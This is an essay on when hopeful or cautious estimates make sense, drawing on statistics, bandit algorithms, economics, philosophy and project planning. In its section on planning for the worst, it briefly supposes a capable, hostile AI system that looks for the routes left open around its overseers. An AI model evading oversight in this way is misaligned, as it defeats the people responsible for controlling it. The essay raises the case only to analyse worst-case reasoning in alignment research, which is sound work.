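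Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria living there, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the bacterium responsible. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers. If a few doctors had trusted the 1954 result less, the field might have found the cause many years earlier.

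However, stubbornness has to wear off eventually. Zollman's communities failed to settle on the better treatment when they combined strong opinions with slow communication. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication helps mainly when the treatments are hard to tell apart and the community is small or gathers little data. In easier cases, scientists who share everything do just as well and agree sooner.

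Mistaken optimists can also cause harm that these models leave out, because other people may base decisions on the inflated forecasts in their papers and grant applications. It seems better for a field to pay some people to work on unlikely ideas and let them say the ideas are unlikely. But perhaps few people would spend twenty years on a method they expected to fail, however good the pay. If so, a field may depend on some researchers overestimating their chances.

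### Working through one proposal

Suppose a researcher asks the funder for £1 million to pursue a new direction, which would be worth £5 million if it worked. About 20% of similar proposals have worked, and she has a good pilot result. The funder judges that such a result is three times as likely if the direction works as if it doesn't, say 60% against 20%. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, so the probability is

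3 / (3 + 4) = 43%

The researcher says her gut feeling is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. That is about three times the odds after the pilot, so she needs further evidence about as strong as the pilot. She may have some if, for example, a new instrument has solved the measuring problem that caused most of the earlier proposals to fail, or another lab has told her about an unpublished success. If she can name nothing except the pilot, she may have counted it twice, which would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, or 69%.

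A researcher's gut feeling can be evidence if she has a track record. If she felt this confident before half of her successful projects and a quarter of her failed ones, her confidence should double the funder's odds that this project will work. But her confidence this time probably comes partly from the pilot, so if the funder has already counted the pilot results in full, her confidence should raise the odds by less than that.

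The funder should also ask how many pilots the researcher ran, because showing only the best of several repeats the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. Suppose the researcher ran three independent versions and showed her only the best. The chance of at least one good result is 1 − 0.4³ = 94% if the direction works, and 1 − 0.8³ = 49% if it doesn't. A good result is then only 1.9 times as likely if the direction works as if it doesn't, so the probability that it works is 32% rather than 43%.

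Whether the disagreement matters depends on what else the funder could do with the money. The proposal is worth about £1.1 million after costs at a 43% chance of success, and £2.5 million at 70%. The project from the start of the section, with a 5% chance of success, was worth £2 million, so the researcher's proposal is the better choice only if its chance is above 60%. Raising the estimate from 43% to 60% would take further evidence that is twice as likely if the direction works as if it fails. The funder should check the 5% estimate just as carefully, because at 3% that project would be worth only £0.8 million and the proposal would be the better choice without further evidence.

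## Decision rules that favour hopeful or cautious estimates

The funder was comparing expected values, so she needed each probability to be as accurate as possible. In many other decisions, the best number to act on is higher or lower than the best estimate. Someone who expects the drive to the airport to take an hour should allow longer, because missing a flight is much worse than waiting for one. The economist Clive Granger used a similar example in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (1999).

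Granger had made the general point thirty years earlier, in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969). Forecasting theory usually assumed that the cost of an error was proportional to its square, so that errors of the same size cost the same in either direction. He thought this was rarely true in business, and suggested adding a constant to the forecast to allow for the unequal costs.

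### Promising a later date than one expects

Suppose a contractor has to promise a delivery date for a machine. Each week of delay after that date costs her £4,000 in penalties, and each week that the machine is ready early costs her £1,000 in storage. Let F(d) be the probability that it is ready by date d. Moving the promise slightly later saves her money at £4,000 a week if the machine isn't ready by d, and costs her £1,000 a week if it is. She should keep moving the date until the two balance:

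4,000 × (1 − F(d)) = 1,000 × F(d), so F(d) = 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,000) = 80%

She should therefore promise the 80th percentile, the date she has an 80% chance of meeting. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives the general rule as F(d) = a/(a + b), where F(d) is the chance of finishing by date d, a is the cost per week of being late, and b is the cost per week of being early. If the costs are equal, she should promise the median date.

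If her forecast is a bell curve centred on week 20 with a standard deviation of five weeks, the 80th percentile is 24.2 weeks. Promising that date costs her £7,000 on average, compared with £10,000 for promising week 20. If the standard deviation is ten weeks, she should promise 28.4 weeks. A fixed safety margin is therefore too large for routine jobs and too small for unfamiliar ones. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when the outcome is very predictable, a fixed margin can lead to larger average losses than no margin.

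The British guidance on rail projects followed the same logic when it added 57% to a budget to give a project an 80% chance of staying within the increased budget. This increase is right if each pound of overrun does four times as much harm as each pound budgeted unnecessarily.

None of this changes the contractor's forecast, which still gives her an even chance of finishing by week 20. If she says only that she "expects" to finish in week 24, her customer may take that as an even chance and add four more weeks for safety. She has a 95% chance of meeting the resulting date, but at the same costs the average bill rises from £7,000 to £8,900. Other people who use her forecast may have different costs. Granger therefore recommended giving the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities, so that each user can choose a number that suits their costs.

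Forecasters also need to know which number people want from them. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value averaged about 1. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked forecast the true expected value each day, while an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist narrowly beat her on the average size of the error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the value was usually well below its mean. The optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, since dividing by a large number shrinks the result. When the statistician knew the measure in advance and chose her forecasts to suit it, she beat both of them on every measure.

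### Whether the belief should lean too

Some psychologists think that when one kind of mistake is worse than another, this can justify a biased belief as well as a cautious or hopeful action. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, argue that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection would have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful one. On their account, an unrealistically hopeful belief can be better than an accurate one when trying and failing does little harm and success brings a large benefit.

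But an accurate belief can lead to the same action. Trying is worthwhile whenever

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, which means p > loss / (gain + loss)

If an engineer would gain £9 million from a new machine that works and lose £1 million from one that fails, trying it is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above 10%. An honest estimate of 20% is therefore enough to justify the attempt. If she convinces herself that the chance is 80%, she will still try, but she may also sell her old machine, which would be sensible only if the new one had at least a 70% chance of working.

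McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief in this way. They argue that a biased belief helps only when something limits people's ability to form accurate ones. (It could also help if confidence made people work harder and so raised the odds of success, but then the odds themselves would depend on the belief.)

### Trying the options one knows least about

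An accurate estimate can also be a poor guide when each choice provides information for the next. Mathematicians study this with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how well each pays. If she always plays the machine with the best average so far, she may never find out that another is better.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple solution called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". The gambler tries every option once, and from then on chooses whichever has the highest

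index = average reward so far + √(2 ln n / n_j)

Here n is the total number of trials so far and n_j is the number for that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as she tries the option more and grows slowly while she tries others. Computer scientists call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty.

Suppose a lab has two methods of growing a crystal, and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Method A works the first time and method B doesn't.

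| Attempts so far | Index for A | Index for B | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0.00 + 1.18 = 1.18 | A, which fails |
| 3 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0.00 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A, which fails |
| 4 | 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29 | 0.00 + 1.67 = 1.67 | B, which succeeds |
| 5 | 0.33 + 1.04 = 1.37 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | B |

A lab that always used the method with the best average would never have returned to B, because B's average was zero and A's can't fall to zero after one success. Researchers abandon promising directions in much the same way. The bonus prevents this without requiring anyone to believe anything false. B's last index of 1.77 can't be a probability of success because it is above 1, and the lab's record with B is still one success in two attempts.

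Auer and colleagues proved a limit on how much the gambler loses, on average, by not always playing the best machine. For two options whose true averages differ by Δ, the loss after n trials is at most

8 ln n / Δ + 4.3 × Δ

If one method works 90% of the time and the other 60%, Δ is 0.3. After 10,000 attempts the limit is about 247 lost successes, whereas always using the worse method would lose 3,000. But for fewer than about 570 attempts, the limit is higher than the loss from always using the worse method, so it is no useful guarantee for a lab that can make only a handful of attempts, though the rule may still work well.

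The proof assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that each option's average reward stays the same. A method that gets better as tools improve breaks the second assumption. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, studies the problem without statistical assumptions about the rewards.

A decision rule can also explore without optimism, by choosing at random. In simulations, Auer and colleagues tested a rule that usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often over time. It nearly always did best when they tuned it well, but its performance fell quickly when they didn't.

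### Choosing from old records

Someone who has only old records and can't run new trials may do better with the opposite rule. Suppose a hospital has records of eleven treatments. Treatment A has a true average benefit of 0.5 points, and 100 patients have had it. The other ten have no effect, and only one patient has had each. Individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the ten single results will usually be well above 0.5, so a hospital that picks the treatment with the highest recorded average will pick a useless one about 97% of the time. The optimizer's curse is especially severe here because the treatments with the least data have the most extreme averages.

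*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proposes subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which it describes as flipping the sign of the exploration bonus. If the penalty is 2/√N, where N is the number of patients, treatment A's average falls by 0.2 and each of the others falls by 2. The hospital then picks a useless treatment only about 10% of the time.

The reason this works is fairly simple. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth. Then

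true value of the chosen treatment
≥ its estimate − its penalty
≥ the best treatment's estimate − the best treatment's penalty
≥ the best treatment's true value − 2 × the best treatment's penalty

The middle step holds because the hospital chose the treatment with the highest estimate after penalties. The chosen treatment is therefore at most 0.4 points worse than the best one, which is twice the best treatment's penalty, however little the hospital knows about the others. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment with several stages.

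This guarantee holds only if the penalties are large enough. With eleven treatments, all the estimates fall within 2/√N of the truth only about 60% of the time, and a 95% guarantee needs penalties of about 2.8/√N. The records must also come from the same conditions in which the hospital will use the treatment.

Pessimism isn't always the better rule for fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues proved in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) that adding a suitable bonus to the estimates, subtracting a penalty from them and leaving them unchanged all have nearly the same worst-case loss. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same data requirement for a pessimistic method as for one that uses the plain estimates.

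Which rule works better depends on what the records cover. Pessimism does well if they contain plenty of data on at least one good option, and optimism does well if they contain plenty of data on all the bad ones, so that whatever remains unknown is good. Xiao and colleagues point out that the second situation is much rarer. If there are ten options and the records cover three of them at random, pessimism has the better mathematical limit on its loss at least 99% of the time. With two options, the rules are about equally likely to do better. People also tend to collect data on options that already looked good, which probably favours pessimism further.

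The lab should favour hopeful estimates and the hospital cautious ones, mainly because the lab would discover a mistake sooner. If it overrates method B, it finds out after a few more attempts and has lost little, whereas a hospital that adopts an overrated treatment based on old records may use it for years before anyone notices.

Discovering an error quickly isn't enough if the error does too much damage. A doctor testing doses of a new drug would soon discover that one was lethal, but UCB1 gives an untried dose the same bonus whether it is harmless or deadly. This problem doesn't arise in Auer and colleagues' proof, because no single trial can lose more than one unit. Testing a very small dose first makes hope safer, since the doctor can learn from a mistake that the patient survives.

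### Choosing without probabilities

All these rules need data or probabilities. The mathematician Abraham Wald's maximin rule needs neither. It tells people to look at the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less gloomy rule, which scores each option as

α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The number α, often known as the optimism index, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at 1 it looks only at the best outcome. Suppose a company has three investment plans, with these payoffs in millions of pounds:

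| Plan | Technology stalls | Slow progress | Fast progress | Worst case | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Bold | −4 | 0 | 14 | −4 | 1.4 | 6.8 |

Maximin selects the safe plan, while Hurwicz's rule selects the balanced plan at α = 0.3 and the bold plan at α = 0.6.

Critics of maximin usually object that following it means giving up almost any gain to improve the worst case slightly. The safe plan pays £2 million more than the balanced plan if the technology stalls, but £6 million or £7 million less otherwise. The balanced plan seems clearly better unless a stall is very likely or a payoff of only £1 million would ruin the company.

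Hurwicz's rule avoids this but uses only the best and worst cases. If the bold plan paid £13 million under slow progress instead of nothing, its score wouldn't change. Gaspars-Wieloch warns that the rule can give "quite illogical and unexpected results" and proposes using wider ranges of good and bad payoffs instead of only the extremes.

Hurwicz's criterion can even rank two options equally when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) notes. An earlier post on the same blog, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), traces the problem to the assumptions behind the criterion. Someone who knows nothing about the possible states of the world arguably shouldn't care which state has which payoff, or whether two states are listed separately or as one when the difference between them doesn't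 affect any option's payoff.

Suppose project X pays (0, 0, 1) in three states and project Y pays (0, 1, 1). Merging the first two states turns X into (0, 1). To a decision-maker who doesn't care which state has which payoff, this is as good as (1, 0). Splitting the first state again gives (1, 1, 0), and rearranging that gives (0, 1, 1), which is Y. She must therefore be indifferent between X and Y, although Y pays more in the second state and the same in the others. A commenter on the post concluded that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the outcomes between the best and the worst.

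The optimism index describes an attitude to risk, not a probability, so a company that sets it at 0.6 has not made a forecast. At α = 0.6, the rule scores the safe plan as if the technology had a 60% chance of stalling and the bold plan as if it had a 60% chance of progressing fast, and nobody could consistently believe both.

### Planning for the worst

Maximin makes more sense when someone is trying to bring about the worst case. Suppose one in a million possible inputs makes a program reveal its passwords. Users typing at random would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one, but an attacker who studies the program might find one in an afternoon. Security engineers therefore plan as though attackers will find any flaw that exists, which is also a reasonable forecast when attackers are skilled and determined.

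Researchers in AI alignment often reason that if an AI system is capable and hostile, blocking most of the routes around its overseers may achieve little, because it will look for the ones that remain. But the training process that produces such a system isn't looking for a way to harm anyone. The risk at that stage depends on how often training produces a hostile system, and the fact that it could do so doesn't make it likely.

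In other cases, people assume the worst case for convenience, without expecting it to happen. Cryptographers design codes as if an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that most messages have no eavesdropper, but a code that withstands eavesdropping will also work in easier conditions. An alignment researcher might similarly assume that nobody will ever be able to read an AI system's internal workings, because she wants a method that works even if nobody can.

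People may also concentrate on bad scenarios because their work makes more difference there. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, in which case it will succeed 99% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is hard, in which case it will succeed half the time. Her project would raise the log odds of success by 0.1 in whichever case she designs it for. In the hard case this raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.5%, and in the easy case from 99% to about 99.1%. Weighting by how likely each case is gives

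hard case: 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 percentage points

easy case: 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.07 percentage points

A researcher who puts the overall chance of successful alignment at 89% should still work on the case where alignment is hard, even though she thinks it unlikely, because her work is more likely to matter there. Someone who read only her research might take her for a pessimist. By the same reasoning, a researcher who thinks alignment will almost certainly fail should often plan for a world that is better than she expects.

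The size of a possible harm can also be a reason for caution. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* proposes looking for measures that reduce the risk of particularly bad outcomes, as an alternative to focusing only on aligning AI with human values. Someone could accept this proposal and still think such outcomes are unlikely.

Worst-case planning becomes an error when people read its assumptions as predictions. Suppose a safety plan could face five independent setbacks, each with a 30% chance of happening. Designing it to survive all five at once may be wise, but the chance that all five happen is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A researcher who has spent years on that scenario may come to see it as normal. She may also reject a cheap plan that would work in 95% of cases because it fails in the one she has been studying, even when no available plan would survive it.

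When a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, the researcher's reply should depend on why she assumed it. If she chose it because her work would matter most there, she can agree that it is unlikely and carry on. If she expects an adversary to bring it about, she needs to give reasons to think the adversary will exist and be capable enough. If she thinks it probable, she has made an ordinary forecast, and she can't support it by pointing out that caution is good practice in security.

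## When confidence changes the chance of success

An engineer who overrates her new machine doesn't make it work better. But a lawyer who expects to lose may argue badly, and a founder who doubts her own company may struggle to hire anyone. In such cases, optimism can be partly self-fulfilling, and it is less clear what an accurate forecast would be.

### The shipowner and the climber

In *The Ethics of Belief*, first given as an address in 1876, the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects his old ship isn't seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he thinks about all the storms the ship has survived until he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks with a load of emigrants, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the owner was guilty of their deaths, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on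 the evidence he had. His general rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

Twenty years later the American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, replied that people who follow this rule avoid errors but also miss truths. He allowed belief without sufficient evidence only when the evidence can't settle the matter and the choice is live (both options seem possible to the person choosing), forced (she can't avoid choosing) and momentous (the opportunity is important and won't come again). He thought scientific questions almost never meet these conditions, so scientists should normally wait for evidence.

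James also had a narrower argument, about facts that depend partly on the believer. James, in *The Sentiment Of Rationality*, imagines that he is stuck on a mountain in the Alps and can escape only by a terrible leap. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. He has to jump, because if he waits he will tire and fall.
2. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can.
3. Confidence will steady him, and doubt will make him hesitate and miss.
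4. Whichever he believes, that he will succeed or that he will fail, he will turn out to be right.
5. If he believes he will succeed, he will live.

He should therefore believe it. In cases like this, James says, "faith creates its own verification".

James and Clifford agree about the ship, since James says that wishes should play no part in beliefs about the stars or the past, and the state of a hull is the same kind of fact. If anything, the owner's confidence made a safe voyage less likely, because he might otherwise have paid for the overhaul.

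Clifford and James disagree about the climber, but less than it seems. If the climber knows that confident people jump better, he has some evidence about what will happen if he is confident. Clifford's rule could therefore allow him, once he is confident, to believe he will probably make it. But he has to become confident first. Clifford also thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, so he could tell the climber to jump without believing he will make it. James's argument then depends on whether a climber who jumps without that belief jumps as well as one who is sure.

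### How much confidence adds

James's climber is either sure of success or sure of failure. To allow for degrees, let b be the probability a person gives to her own success, and let f(b) be her real chance when she has that much confidence. Her belief is accurate when f(b) = b. Suppose that

f(b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

The only accurate belief is then 50%, because b = 0.2 + 0.6b gives b = 0.5. If she believes 90% instead, her real chance rises by 24 percentage points to 74%, but she still overestimates it by 16 points. Even complete certainty would raise her chance only to 80%, so James's promise that the believer will be right would fail one time in five.

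She also loses the extra 24 points if she learns from experience. If she notices that she succeeds 74% of the time and lowers her confidence to match, her chance falls to 64%. Adjusting again lowers it to 59%, and further adjustments eventually bring it to 50%.

The Brier score no longer rewards honesty in this situation. Its expected value is f(1 − f) + (b − f)², which is 0.25 for the accurate belief of 50% but a better 0.22 for the overconfident 90%, because her confidence has made success more predictable. Forecasts of 100% and 0% would both score 0.20, so a forecaster could also improve her score on her own projects by giving up on them.

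Now suppose she commits herself fully only if she thinks success is more likely than not. Her chance of success is 10% if her confidence is below 50%, and 70% if it is above. Either 10% or 70% would then be an accurate belief, and experience will confirm whichever she holds. She should choose 70% if she can, and there is no better case for choosing a hopeful belief, because she gives up no accuracy by doing so.

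This doesn't justify overconfidence, since her chance would still be 70% if she believed it was 95%. Mild encouragement wouldn't help either, because if a friend raised her confidence from 10% to 40%, her chance would stay at 10% and her forecast would be 30 points too high.

More than one belief can be accurate only if, at some level of confidence, an extra percentage point of confidence adds more than a point to the chance of success. The obvious examples of such a strong effect involve groups. James describes a few robbers looting a whole train of individually brave passengers. Each passenger expects to be shot if he resists, because he thinks nobody will back him up. If they all expected the whole carriage to resist, they would resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. Bank runs work the same way, since a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to.

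But a single passenger who privately becomes certain of victory will probably just get shot. The outcome depends on what the passengers expect of each other, and an agreement or a signal can change that more reliably than private faith. On crowdfunding sites that charge backers only if a project reaches its target, people don't even need to believe the target will be met before they pledge.

On hard technical projects, much of the outcome is usually out of reach of anyone's confidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new battery chemistry can work at all, and confidence matters only if it can:

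f(b) = 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.6b)

The accurate belief is about 7%. A team that was 90% sure would triple its chance to 22% but still overestimate it fourfold. James wrote M for the world apart from the believer and x for the believer's contribution, and warned against assuming that x is too small to matter. In the leap, x accounts for nearly everything, but one researcher's confidence has very little effect on whether medicine will cure a particular disease.

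Even where people control the outcome, the effect of confidence may be modest. Confident people often perform better, but success also makes people confident, so researchers have to change people's confidence to measure its effect. In experiments published in 2015, Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore found that making people more optimistic about a task increased their persistence but improved their performance less than other people had predicted. If that is typical, f(b) has a shallow slope for most individual tasks.

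### When optimism pays in economic models

Some optimism can be worthwhile even when confidence raises the chance of success only slightly. Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, model a lawyer who chooses which cases to take and argues better when she remembers winning often. She sometimes blames a defeat on unusual circumstances, such as an unsympathetic jury, and leaves it out when she recalls her record. This makes her too hopeful, so she takes some cases she should refuse.

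They prove that if confidence improves her performance at all, a small amount of this bias makes her better off in the long run. Starting from an accurate belief, a slight rise in confidence makes her take only a few extra cases, all close to breaking even. She loses almost nothing by taking them, and her chance of winning improves in every case she takes.

The best amount of optimism depends on how much confidence changes the chance of success. Suppose a win is worth £10,000 and the cost of taking a case is equally likely to be anything from zero to £10,000. The lawyer takes a case whenever she thinks the expected winnings exceed the cost. In the table, the weak effect is f(b) = 0.4 + 0.2b and the strong effect is f(b) = 0.2 + 0.6b. A belief of 50% is accurate in both.

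| Her belief | Real chance, weak effect | Average profit per case offered | Real chance, strong effect | Average profit per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | £1,250 | 50% | £1,250 |
| 67% | 53% | £1,333 | 60% | £1,778 |
| 90% | 58% | £1,170 | 74% | £2,610 |
| 100% | 60% | £1,000 | 80% | £3,000 |

With the weak effect, the best belief is about 67%, which raises her profit by 7%. To stay that confident, she would have to forget three out of every seven defeats. At 90%, she does worse than she would with an accurate belief. With the strong effect, she should be as confident as possible. Few people know which effect applies to them, so the proof that some optimism helps is hard to use.

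She might do better still by using accurate figures to choose her cases and then feeling confident in court. Compte and Postlewaite doubt that she could do both, because working out the accurate figures would remind her of her defeats. But a colleague could choose the cases for her.

*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* compared American college debaters' predictions with the results of their debates. In the confidence-enhanced performance model, experienced debaters should predict more accurately without necessarily becoming less biased. But this could also happen if debaters were simply wishful and learned from practice, so the test can't establish that confidence helps debaters win.

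In a 2002 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, confidence helps because people give too much weight to immediate effort. Suppose a task takes £40 worth of effort today and may bring £100 later. It is worth doing if the chance of success is above 40%. But if today's effort feels like £60 worth, the person will do the task only if she thinks the chance is above 60%. If the true chance is 50%, she will wrongly put it off unless she is overconfident. She could also get herself to start, without any false belief, by leaving £15 with a friend who keeps it if she doesn't try.

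The agent in Bénabou and Tirole's model can try to forget bad news, but she knows she does this and takes it into account. As Compte and Postlewaite point out, her beliefs are therefore right on average, so the model is more about managing confidence than lasting overconfidence.

### Positive illusions

In 1988, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued more broadly that most mentally healthy people overrate themselves, their control over events and their futures, and that these "positive illusions" make them happier and more productive. Part of their evidence came from the early experiments on depressive realism, which have since held up poorly.

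In 1994 Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed the claim that positive illusions promote mental health. One problem was that researchers often treated a flattering self-image as an illusion without checking whether it was true. In 2001 Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer compared students' opinions of their academic ability with their academic records. Students who overrated themselves felt better in the short run, but their self-esteem and well-being declined during college, and they were no more likely to get good grades or graduate.

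Later evidence gives more support to Taylor and Brown on well-being. A 2018 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrate themselves tend to be better adjusted, even according to others who know them. Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared rival explanations in five studies with 2,823 people, using reasoning and vocabulary tests to check how accurately people rated their own ability. Most measures of adjustment depended mainly on how highly people rated themselves, whether or not the rating was inflated. If so, a capable person who knows she is capable gets most of the benefit without an illusion. These studies are also mostly correlational, and feeling well could make people think highly of themselves.

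Shelley Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer found in 1995 that people are more realistic while deciding whether to do something and more optimistic once they are planning how to do it. The planning stage seems a sensible time for optimism, but a long project involves repeated decisions about whether to continue, and each needs a realistic forecast.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

Optimism may also help by getting people to start. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate their ability to solve problems. If they saw the difficulties clearly, they would turn down projects they could complete. In his account, a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, so people start because of an "erroneously presumed absence of a challenge" and have to be creative once the difficulties appear.

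Hirschman based this on eleven projects. One was a paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, which lost its bamboo supply when the local bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began trying other crops, and Hirschman counted the mill as a success. The mill later failed disastrously, which even Lavagnon Ika, one of Hirschman's defenders, accepts.

Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, concluded that ignorance is bad for planning because it leads people to start projects they shouldn't. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea using records of 2,062 large projects. Costs averaged 39% above forecast, and use in the first year was about 10% below it. Among the 327 projects with figures for both, benefits beat their forecast by more than costs did in only 22%. That 22% included Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than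 expected but attracted 90% more traffic.

This is good evidence that the hiding hand isn't typical, but the test doesn't measure whether projects were worth building. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £200 million. If both forecasts are wrong by the average amounts, it costs £139 million and brings benefits of £180 million. The railway is still worth building, with a net benefit of £41 million, but it counts against Hirschman. A bridge with higher benefits than expected counts in his favour even if accurate forecasts would have led to the same decision.

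Hirschman's argument also gives no reason to prefer ignorance to full knowledge. Suppose a planner expects a dam to cost £100 million and bring £120 million in benefits, when the true figures are £140 million and £200 million. She will wrongly reject the dam if she learns only the true cost, but she will build it if she learns both figures. The danger is in correcting only half of a forecast. In Flyvbjerg's data, forecasts usually overestimate benefits as well as underestimating costs.

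Three scholars replied to Flyvbjerg's test in 2018. Lepenies (2018) argued that it was a mistake to judge a qualitative idea by large-sample statistics. Flyvbjerg (2018) answered in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that Hirschman had said people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about frequency, and he seems to be right. Graham Room objected that the test leaves out a project's wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg cited a review that found wider benefits, where they exist, usually add 10% to 20%, too little to close the average gap between costs and benefits.

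Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man and offered his own data. According to Flyvbjerg, Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory on a seven-point scale. He found the planning fallacy, meaning higher costs and lower benefits than expected, in only 3% of them, and the hiding hand four times as often. Flyvbjerg objected that supervisors may remember their own projects too favorably. He added that Ika had counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have classed 57% of projects as successes. Even taken at face value, the survey would put the hiding hand at about one project in eight, too few to call it typical.

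*Abolish, Accept, Apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) discusses the Sydney Opera House, which cost about fourteen times its first estimate and opened ten years late. Few Australians would now give it up, and figures for its first year would not include most of its value. But people remember the opera house because it turned out so well, and have forgotten many other buildings that began with equally bad estimates.

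### Commitment without belief

Hirschman and James both assume that people need to expect success before they will commit to something hard. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a counterexample in 1978. A man presses as hard as he can on his pen because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that the tenth will be legible, but he is certainly trying to make it so.

Berislav Marušić defends a bolder view in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Suppose a smoker resolves to quit, knowing that only about one in twenty people who try without help are smoke-free a year later. Marušić argues that because smoking is up to her, she should decide what to do rather than predict it. If she has good enough reasons to quit, she can rationally believe that she will, against the evidence. On his view, if she said "I'm quitting, but I'll probably be smoking by spring," she would be treating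 her own decision as if it were somebody else's.

But most of the people who relapsed had presumably resolved to quit too. If she is certain she will succeed, she has no reason to get rid of the cigarettes in the house, which someone who feared a relapse would do first. A friend betting on her should use the one-in-twenty figure. Marušić's argument also covers only what is up to the person. It can apply to a mathematician's resolution to work on a conjecture for five years, but not to whether the conjecture is true.

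Hope may motivate people without changing their forecasts. Philosophers have traditionally defined hope as wanting something and thinking it possible but not certain. Adrienne Martin objects in *How We Hope* (2014) that two people can share the same desire and the same odds and still differ in hope. She imagines two cancer patients in a trial that gives each a less than 1% chance of a cure. One takes part mainly to help future patients, while the chance of a cure keeps the other going. Martin argues that the second patient treats the small chance as reason enough to imagine a recovery and plan for one, without thinking a cure any more likely than the first patient does.

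Philip Pettit proposed in 2004 that a strongly hopeful person acts as though the good outcome were more likely than she believes, so that she doesn't lose heart at every piece of bad news. Acting this way can cause the same trouble as a false belief if it spreads to other decisions, such as whether to keep some savings. But if James's climber can accept that his chance is 50% and still jump as though he were sure, he doesn't need to deceive himself. James's argument applies only if believing he will succeed makes him jump better than acting as though he believed it.

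### Warnings that prevent disasters

Pessimistic forecasts can also change outcomes, often in ways that make the forecasts false. Suppose a town will build a flood wall only if experts put the chance of a flood at 50% or more. The chance is 80% without the wall and 5% with it. No number the experts announce can be accurate, because a forecast of 50% or more leads the town to build the wall, which lowers the chance to 5%, and a lower forecast leaves it at 80%.

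When a forecast could change what people do, forecasters can give a separate forecast for each choice. They might tell a town that its chance of flooding is 80% without a flood wall and 5% with one. Both forecasts can be accurate, and the town can see why it should build the wall. Similarly, in March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody did anything to stop it. The actual toll was far lower, but this doesn't show that the researchers were too pessimistic, because people did a great deal to stop the disease.

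A single forecast can be accurate if people respond gradually. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that when the response to a public prediction changes smoothly, at least one prediction will still come true. Suppose each extra point of predicted risk prompts enough work on the town's defences to remove half a point of real risk:

chance of a flood = 0.6 − 0.5 × (announced chance)

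The accurate forecast for a flood is 40%. If the experts announce 90% instead, the chance falls to 15%, so they may be tempted to exaggerate. But a flood would then follow only about one in seven of their 90% forecasts, and people would probably begin to ignore the experts. The exaggeration could also make the town spend far more on defences than they are worth.

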